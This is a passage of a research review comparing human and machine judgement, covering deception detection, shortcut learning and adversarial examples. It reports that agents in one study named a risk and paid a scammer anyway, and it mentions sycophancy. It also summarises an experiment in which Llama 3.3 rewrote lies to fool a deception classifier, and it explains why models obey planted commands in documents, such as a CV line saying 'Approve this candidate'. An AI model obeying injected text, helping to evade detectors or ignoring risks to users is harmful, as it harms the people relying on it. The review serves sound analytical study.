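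Markowitz and Levine argue persuasively that a theory gives the model a rule for judging statements that contain no clear evidence, but does not supply the missing evidence. They point out that the task also excluded what they consider the two best ways to catch a lie, external evidence and a confession. Accuracy also varied more than the averages show. On one set of interviews about cheating, it ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory, so a rule that suits one situation can be badly wrong in another.

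### Rewriting lies to fool a classifier

Researchers can also test what a language model has learned about lying by asking it to imitate a liar. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained a classifier on short personal stories, some real and some invented. It classified about 78% of them correctly. The researchers then asked people and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to rewrite stories so that the classifier would change its label, while preserving the meaning. Each person and the model had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt.

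| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

When people tried to make a story sound true, they added the sensory and contextual detail that psychologists associate with real memories and used fewer words about thinking. They did the reverse when they tried to make a story sound false. Llama made its stories more detailed and used fewer words about thinking in both cases.

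Telling Llama to make a lie sound true had an effect beyond that of rewriting alone. When the researchers had it paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When they told it to make the lies sound true, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. With true stories, both kinds of rewriting failed almost completely.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a representation of the cues that make a text sound deceptive. They suggest that training models to be honest may be partly responsible, because developers often define honesty as factual accuracy, and training for accuracy would teach a model little about how liars write.

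A less ambitious explanation is that Llama's polished prose may have contained features that the classifier, which had learned from stories people wrote, happened to associate with truth. Llama could then have learned what lies tend to look like and still be unable to write text that this classifier would reject. The experiment used only one classifier, and Llama had no examples to follow. Pfründer and colleagues recognise that even the human attackers may have found weaknesses in this particular classifier rather than real signs of lying. A good next test would be to show the rewritten stories to other classifiers and human judges.

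Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a classifier on text from the public. A liar could ask a chatbot to rewrite a false statement, and an innocent summary or translation might also remove what the classifier relies on. The percentages may slightly overstate the risk, because the researchers attacked only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme after almost any change.

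### Why the accuracy figures don't form a ranking

The judges did different tasks with different information, so the averages don't show that classifiers beat language models or roughly match people who know the situation.

| Average accuracy | Judges | Material | What else they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | People | Strangers' statements, usually on video | Nothing |
| 75% | People in the experiments by Blair and colleagues | Statements from people whose situation the judges knew something about | Facts the researchers had chosen as relevant |
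| 74% | Trained classifiers in the review by Loconte and colleagues | Written or transcribed statements | Many labelled examples, usually from the same collection |
| 55% | Four language models tested by Markowitz and Levine | Reviews and transcripts | The principles of a deception theory |

A classifier trained on thousands of hotel reviews has an advantage that no human judge in these experiments had, but it would lose much of that advantage with a different kind of lie. The people with context were helped instead by facts about the case. The language models' accuracy and their bias toward judging statements true changed greatly with the material, so the similarity between the 54% and the 55% does not mean that people and models judge in the same way.

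In the closest thing to a fair comparison, people scored above 70% on a set of interviews and gemini-1.5-flash did worse than chance. However, gemini-1.5-flash is a small model and is now two years old.

A more useful experiment would give people and a current model the same statements, then give both the same relevant facts and measure how much each improves. No published study seems to have done this with a 2026 model, or to have let such a model question the speaker. Some of the transcripts in Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study include an interviewer's questions, but a person had asked them years earlier, and the models could not ask their own.

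## Theories of why trained systems rely on surface patterns

The program that learned to recognise hospitals instead of pneumonia had found a rule its developers did not intend. There are several theories of why training produces such rules so readily. Some concern which of the available cues a network learns, and others concern why adversarial examples work. Researchers developed most of these theories using small images and artificial data, and rarely with lies or scams in mind, so applying them to deception takes some care.

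### How training produces a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Most possible rules fail even on the training examples. In a task of telling stars from moons, for instance, a rule that calls any picture with a white pixel a star fails because the moons have white pixels too. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new pictures of the same kind, often because the network has memorised individual pictures. A shortcut works on both sets of pictures and fails only when conditions change, whereas the intended rule continues to work.

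When a network is trained on photographs of cows on grass, responding to grass reduces its error, and nothing in the training procedure distinguishes the grass from the cow. Once the network gets most of the photographs right, little error remains to push it to learn what a cow looks like. The test photographs show grass too, so they don't reveal the problem.

More photographs would not help if they also showed cows on grass. Removing one misleading cue may not help either. Amazon's hiring tool learned a preference for men from past decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't fix this, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, could still reveal gender.

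A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. The network that sorted stars and moons by position had a separate connection to every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

Animals take shortcuts too. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, some of the same researchers describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtly different colours, despite their poor colour vision, but the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell.

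Shortcut learning describes failures better than it predicts them. After a network fails under new conditions, researchers can easily say that it had learned a shortcut. To predict the failure, they would need to know beforehand which rule would be easiest for the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the combination of the network, the data, the measure of error and the training procedure.

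### An example with two cues

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 online shops, half of them fake. Judging a shop by whether its layout looks amateurish is easy and gives the right answer for 950 of them. Checking whether the web address belongs to the company named on the page always gives the right answer, but it is harder because it means combining two pieces of information.

| Rule the classifier learned | Ordinary test | Layout becomes uninformative | Layout cue reverses |
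|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by layout | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Judge by address | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows what would happen if fraudsters bought professional designs while small honest shops kept their old pages, so that the layout was misleading in 95% of cases. A reversal like this is more likely in detecting deception than in recognizing cows, because a fraudster who learns which cue a detector uses has a reason to fake it.

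But the address rule makes fewer errors even on the training data, so a system trained to reduce error should eventually learn it.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks almost exactly this choice. The easy cue was a number that was positive for one category and negative for the other, except in 10% of examples, where it was uninformative, so the best rule using only this number was right 95% of the time. Each harder cue was a number whose range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the two categories. Any one of these harder cues was enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories.

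When the networks had only the harder cues, they reached 100% accuracy on new examples. With the easy cue added, they reached about 95%. When the researchers scrambled the easy cue so that it carried no information, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, because the networks had ignored the harder cues completely. They still got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right, apparently by memorising most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that explained them.

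Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence of cause because the researchers changed one cue at a time. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer will rely on the easy cue in a simplified version of the task. But their data were artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers have relied on such data because they lack a general definition of a "feature". The paper gives a rigorous treatment, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

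Shah and colleagues can explain failures outside the laboratory only by assuming that misleading cues are usually the simple ones. This seems plausible for scams, since a page's layout is easier to process than the relation between a company and its web address, but it may not always be true. A simplicity bias can also do harm without any misleading cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group than another, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for it.

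### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias concerns which cue a network learns first, and gradient starvation is an explanation of why it may never learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the mathematics for cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers use in training.

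With two categories, the cross-entropy error on one example is log(1 + e^−m), where m is how strongly the network's output favours the correct answer. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). When the network is undecided, m is 0 and the influence is 0.5. When m is 4, the network is about 98% confident in the correct answer, and the influence is 0.018, about 28 times weaker.

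Suppose the classifier of online shops has reached that confidence on the 950 shops that the layout identifies correctly. The web address is informative for all 950, but the network now learns very little about it from them. The 50 exceptions still influence training strongly, but the network can reduce its error on those shops by memorising them.

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the problem with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its error is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it chess, although the book contains all the information needed to learn it.

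The researchers proved that this happens in a simplified case, with an extremely wide network, two categories and two features that overlap slightly in the training examples. Making the stronger feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. Formally, dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one.

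Researchers trained a network to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Each digit was coloured red or green, and the colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The network's accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in the test. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test.

This shows how much a reversed cue can hurt performance, but unlike in the example of the shops, colour was the better cue in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time, and even an ideal learner would have used colour.

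A stronger test of the theory is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the problem goes away. The researchers tried this by adding a penalty for large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming very confident from one cue. Accuracy with reversed colours rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but it was less confident about them, so the shapes could outweigh them. However, the researchers chose the settings using the reversed test data, which a developer would not normally have.

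Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest cue remains reliable, a network that ignores the weaker ones is less likely to memorise chance patterns in its training data.

### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data favour neither cue. If layout and address had both been right for all 1,000 shops, one classifier could have used layout and another address, and both could have got the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, may then determine which model the developer gets.

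They distinguish this from cases in which the data favour the wrong rule. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate program on that data had to use the ink. We expect every copy of such a program to fail the same way when the ink is missing.

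With underspecification, copies of a model fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point, and compared them on stress tests, which check how a model behaves under specific new conditions. Models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests differed on the stress tests in every area they tried, including medical imaging and language. The arbitrary details must have caused these differences, since nothing else changed.

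A strong simplicity bias should push every copy toward the same easy cue, as it did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues across several types of network, whereas underspecification should make the copies differ. Developers can find out which applies by training several copies and testing each under changed conditions. They can't assume that a new copy of a scam detector is safe because an earlier copy passed.

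### Adversarial examples as the sum of many small changes

Adversarial examples are harder to explain by easy cues that people can see, because the altered image can look the same as the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular and had pockets of error between the examples they had learned.

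A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise every number whose weight is positive and lower every number whose weight is negative, so that all the changes push the total the same way:

change in the total = size of each change × average size of the weights × number of inputs

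Suppose each input value runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker can change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, a limit researchers often use. If the average weight has a size of 0.05, the attacker can change the total across 3,072 inputs by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. That is enough to lower a two-category classifier's confidence in the right answer from 90% to about 7%. With only 30 inputs, the total would change by about 0.05.

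Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes to the 3,072 numbers typically move the total by about 0.09, which is 55 times less than deliberate changes do. So a classifier can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on one that someone has altered much less noticeably.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by using it to design an attack. Their method calculates which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the same amount in one step. If networks were highly irregular, such a crude method should often fail. On handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. It also raised a simple weighted-sum classifier's error rate at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were fairly large (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), though people could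 still read the digits.

The attack's success shows that approximate linearity is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the only cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time. If a network were close to a weighted sum, the direction would hardly change and the extra steps would add little.

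### Adversarial examples as real but fragile patterns

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the network gave weight to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the patterns help predict the right answer. People cannot see them, but training for accuracy alone does not favor a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that is equally informative.

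They define a feature f as a function that turns an image x into a number, and a label y as either +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning the feature tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify ordinary images but misleads it when someone tampers with the images.

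Their relabelling experiment tested whether such features exist:

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and chose another category, such as cat.
2. They altered the image slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set, so that people would think the labels were wrong.
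4. They trained a new network on these images and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with the correct labels.

The new network classified the ordinary images well, although only the faint pattern that the researchers had added connected the altered images with their new labels. That pattern must therefore also occur in real images of cats, and can't just be a meaningless quirk of the first network.

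In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than one trained on the original images. This is strong evidence that fragile features contribute to the problem, because changing the data reduced the vulnerability.

The account also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile features. But Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and cite work by Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that do not use such features. People can also sometimes perceive the features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would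 give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

The linear and feature accounts are compatible, because a network could be adding up thousands of faint patterns, each slightly informative. Researchers continue to propose other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

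### Adversarial examples as a problem of geometry

Salvatore and colleagues start from the set of all possible images x that a network assigns to a category c with confidence p(c | x) above a threshold, usually 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for c.

Most of these images look nothing like the category. To find some, the researchers start with random noise and adjust it step by step until the network is, say, 90% confident that it shows a cat. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly noted in 2020 that networks confidently label a huge range of patterns as guitars.

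The researchers then estimate how many dimensions the set has, which is roughly the number of independent ways its images can vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If images varied equally in ten directions and no others, the ratio would be 10. A second measure uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, but for sets with very many dimensions it gives only a lower bound on the number.

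They applied both to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and to an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of them correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%:

| Measure | Photographs of one category | Images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | about 20 | at least 500 |

The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 dimensions with about 20, but those figures come from different measures. Using the same measure for both, the comparison is 3,060 with 10, or at least 500 with 20. The gap is very large either way. It was also large for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and CLIP's set was about as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

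If a set extends in nearly every direction, it will come close to nearly every image. A sheet of paper leaves most of a room far away, whereas a balloon that almost fills the room is near everything. In the same way, a photograph of a dog may be very close to an image that the network accepts as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

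average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

D is the number of dimensions in the whole space, d is the number in the set, and R is the set's average radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a set of 20 dimensions and 2 for a set of 3,060. The second term depends on the size of the set. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell from about 500 for sets with few dimensions to about 50 for sets that used every dimension. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 512.

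A squared distance of 50 is still too far for a typical attack, which can change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255 and so cover a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model therefore explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but it does not by itself explain why real attacks succeed.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions, and that those sets are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found that both predictions held across 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The squared distance ranged from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions to almost zero for those with the most. The participation ratio for the most robust networks was about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times that of the photographs. A few of the images that these networks accepted were recognisable as horses,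 dogs or deer.

This evidence is correlational. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions, so whatever made some of them robust could have reduced that number as a side effect. A better test would be to reduce the number of dimensions directly and see whether robustness improves.

There are also reasons to be careful with the measurements:

- The two predictions are closely linked. Each sample starts as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops when the network is confident enough. If a network needs only a tiny change, its samples will remain almost as varied as the noise.
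- Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore selects unusually convincing images for them, and this could account for some of the difference.
- The human side of the comparison consists of ordinary photographs. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a grainy picture, so the photographs understate how much people accept. Still, nobody would call the noise images cats, so a large gap almost certainly exists.

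Salvatore and colleagues argue that reducing the number of dimensions is necessary for robustness. Their results make this a good hypothesis, but Ilyas and colleagues have stronger evidence about causes, because they changed the supposed cause in their experiments and observed the effect.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar weakness, in which vast numbers of nonsense sequences lead to the same next word. But prompt injection can use a plain sentence, and usually needs no nonsense or hidden pattern. The difficulty is knowing who wrote the planted text.

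A language model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. The words "Approve this candidate" look the same to it whether the recruiter wrote them or an applicant hid them in a CV, except for their position and the surrounding text.

Developers mark where each part of the input begins, usually with special tokens, and train models to give some parts priority. The software can stop outsiders from inserting these tokens. However, the model has to learn from examples what the tokens mean, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction between parts. The model combines information from many tokens as it processes the input, so a sentence does not keep a label of its source that a later step could check.

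Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may ask an assistant to follow a recipe or fill in a form according to the notes at the top. The same kind of sentence can be legitimate or an attack, depending on what the user wanted.

The theory of shortcuts may also help explain why models obey attackers' commands. In training, most sentences phrased as commands presumably come from someone the model should obey. The model could therefore learn to rely on the phrasing, which is easy to detect and usually right, rather than the source, which is always relevant but harder to identify. The phrasing would then mislead the model when the command comes from an attacker. The experiments on images and artificial data do not test this hypothesis. Researchers could test it by changing only a sentence's marked source and measuring how often the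 model obeys.

These theories are less helpful in explaining why some agents in the study by Wu and colleagues named a specific risk and then paid the scammer anyway, because those agents had noticed the contextual cue. Training that rewards finished tasks and satisfied users might explain some of these cases, as it might explain sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. The fault would then be in what training rewards a model for doing after it has picked up the right cue.

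## Experiments on image recognition compared with human sight

The theories of shortcuts and fragile features imply that image networks respond to patterns that people ignore or cannot see. Researchers test this by giving people and networks the same images and comparing the answers. Because they control what each image contains, they can often tell which cue caused the answers to differ. However, most of the images are artificial, and few resemble anything a fraudster would make.

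In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone objected that many comparisons of human and machine vision confuse performance with competence. Competence is what a person or machine can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A person might be unaffected by a faint change in the pixels only because the human eye cannot register it. A network might call a meaningless pattern a guitar partly because it has no way to answer "none of these". Firestone advised giving people and machines similar limits and similar tasks before concluding that they see differently.

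### Texture against shape

Two years before their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Since the shape and the texture point to different answers, the answer shows which one counted for more. Their measure, shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither:

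shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. One of them, ResNet-50, scored 22.1% and classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

The design met some of the conditions Firestone later asked for. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, which limits further processing in the brain and makes the task more like a network's single pass. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues also used only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised separately, so the networks had learned what a cat looks like even when they chose "elephant".

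The networks relied on texture largely because of their training data. A network that processed only small squares of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so training on such photographs does little to make a network learn whole shapes. When the researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

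Later models came closer to human preferences without that special training. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their model, more than five times the size of the largest earlier one of its type, matched human shape and texture preferences more closely than any before it. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* When asked to pick a category, these models had a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8%. Changing only the wording of the instructions could move the figure between 49% and 72%, and pushing a model toward texture was often easier than toward shape.

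Those are apparently the newest published figures for general-purpose vision-language models on the original images, and they cover models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4V. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent test. On small images with conflicting cues, ordinary networks mostly followed texture, while networks whose training also used language shifted clearly toward shape. It's hard to tell from these results how much the leading commercial models of 2026 would rely on shape or texture.

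### Problems with the elephant-skinned cat

The famous contrast between 96% and 22% probably exaggerates the difference between people and AI systems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images and in a new set. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, participants scored 0.73 for the original shapes but only 0.29 for the original textures. People who cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be will choose the shape, whatever their natural preference.

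The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. This matters because standard networks did badly on both cues. When Kim and colleagues let these networks choose among all the categories they knew, the networks named the shape in 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%. A network's shape bias can also rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures.

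In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found faults in the original study that pushed people and networks in opposite directions. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to respond to.

The researchers' own experiment had no conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs and weakened one cue at a time by cutting the picture into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffling them, smoothing away fine texture, or removing colour. Twenty people saw the altered images for 200 milliseconds each and either chose a name from a written list or pressed a button to say the image was unclear. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs people and three networks kept.

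| What the researchers weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (9 pieces) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape (36 pieces) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and weren't especially biased toward texture. I put less weight on that conclusion than on the comparison with people, because the image alterations differed in strength.

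By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the fine texture, while cutting the picture into 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Within each row, however, people and networks were tested on pictures with the same damage, and the older ResNet-50 performed much worse than people.

CLIP, which matches images with text, came within three percentage points of people in every row. The claim that machines rely on texture where people rely on shape is therefore out of date as a general description. However, most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and harder ones might again show a gap between CLIP and people. The data also affect which features a network relies on. In the same study, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

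### Whether adversarial images affect people

Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool neural networks, can also influence people, though popular accounts often describe people as unaffected. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs very briefly and found that the alterations shifted their answers. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and still found small but reliable effects on which category people thought an image resembled.

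The first result could have come from haste, since people who only glimpse an image have little chance to correct a first impression. The second result shows that haste is not a sufficient explanation. An earlier finding was that people can often guess which label a computer will give an adversarial image. Together, these results suggest that some of the patterns networks use are faintly meaningful to people too.

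Small alterations to a picture therefore affect people too, but much less than they affect an ordinary network. People lean slightly toward "cat" when asked which picture is more catlike, whereas the network calls a dog a cat. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that small pixel changes also made two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, less accurate at answering questions about pictures.

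This comparison is unequal, as Firestone's objection highlights. An attacker with access to a network's weights can calculate which change to an image will disrupt its recognition most, and nobody can do that for a person's visual system. The people in these experiments saw images designed to fool machines. Their resistance to those images is well established, but nobody knows how well they would resist images designed to fool their own brains.

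### Images on which robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers, which are trained to keep their answers when an image is altered slightly, categorize images more as people do. They used images designed to make two such classifiers disagree.

They chose four classifiers and eight categories, including lions, golden retrievers and race cars. To make an image, they assigned each of two classifiers a different category, say lion and race car, and searched for settings of an image generator that made both classifiers confident. Formally, the search minimised

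−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned categories. The total is close to zero only when the first classifier is nearly certain of a lion and the second is nearly certain of a race car. Working through a generator kept the results object-like. An earlier version of the method, which changed pixels directly, had often produced images that people could not recognise at all when two robust classifiers disagreed.

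Reznik and colleagues made three images for every combination of classifiers and categories, 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged them, with ten people judging each image. For each image, they chose between two categories with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A classifier's answer was whichever of the same two categories it scored as more likely.

On images designed to set it against another, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Confusing images don't explain the gap, because the classifiers matched people 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain and 45.3% to 54.5% of the time when all ten people agreed. Two of the classifiers corresponded weakly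 with people on a measure that also took confidence into account.

The design forced the four scores to average about 50%, because whichever category a person chose, it matched exactly one of the two conflicting predictions. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The scores near 50% therefore show that none of the four classifiers was clearly more like people than the others on these images.

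The four classifiers' results on images designed against other models are better evidence of a general difference. On those images, they matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, well above chance but less often than the human majority did. Another 17 robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the images, agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

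That last comparison answers Firestone's objection better than any other experiment here. People and classifiers had the same two options, neither was the target of the attack, and the standard was how well people agree with each other, which allows for ordinary human differences. The gap of 14 percentage points is real, though much smaller than the headline result suggests. It doesn't measure how often robust classifiers and people disagree about everyday photographs, because the images came from a search for disagreements.

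Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better were not detectably closer to people in their judgements, though with so few classifiers, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, there is good reason to expect that a network can become more robust without judging images more as people do. Robust training teaches it how to treat slight alterations of real photographs, but little about where the boundary between lions and race cars should be.

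### Large changes that a network ignores

An adversarial example usually changes a network's answer while people see the same thing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed this. Its method started with a small photograph that a network classified correctly, then adjusted the pixels so that the image differed from the original by at least a set amount while the network's confidence in its answer stayed high. At the largest differences, the objects turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the same label with close to 100% confidence.

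In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, which were small and blurry, and 8% of the most heavily altered ones. They answered "cannot tell" for 83% of those altered photographs. The drop is too large to dismiss, although the human figures are imprecise because the 8% comes from only 12 judgements.

It makes little difference here that people had a "cannot tell" option and the network did not, although this looks like the unfairness Firestone described. A developer could have the network decline to answer when its confidence is low. But Borji found that two standard checks based on the network's output flagged none of the images, so high confidence did not mean that the picture still showed anything.

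The surviving pattern was mostly specific to the network that the method had targeted. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the most altered images, but that was more than the 14.5% it managed on photographs with the same amount of random noise. Borji tested a small network of a type that tends to rely on shape, and it did slightly worse, even though the method destroyed texture much faster than edges. Relying more on shape therefore doesn't necessarily make a network recognise what people recognise.

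### Written words in a picture

An attacker can put a misleading word in a scene without calculating anything. According to *QuISE* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that CLIP could classify a picture by a written label instead of the object shown, and later work found similar effects in models that answer questions. *SCAM* (2025) provides photographs of real objects beside misleading handwritten words, and of the same scenes without the words, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the writing. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

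The 26% figure covers only models. Conflicting words also affect people. In the Stroop test, people are slower to name the colour of ink when the word spells a different colour, though they usually still get it right. A proper comparison would have to test people on the same pictures and questions as the models.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) compares people and recent models on the same images. Each of the 300 images contained two phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people read the shaded phrase correctly 96.3% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, almost always read the outlines but got the shaded phrase right at most 1% of the time.

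Explaining the trick didn't help. The researchers told the models that there were two phrases, described how each one looked and asked them to ignore the outlines on the second reading. Some models then reported a second phrase more often, but it was usually unrelated to the shading.

When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 pixels across to 64, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded phrase 93.7% to 100% of the time, about as well as people. The models could therefore read such letters, and failed only when sharper ones lay on top. Firestone wanted experiments to make this distinction. The full-size test was also easier for people in one respect, because they could squint or move back from the screen, while each model had to answer from a single image at a fixed size.

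Software that gave a model both sizes would probably recover both phrases, at least for this one font. But its developers would first have to suspect that an image might contain a second message, while the participants were told only to write down all the text they could read.

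## Experiments on language models given misleading text

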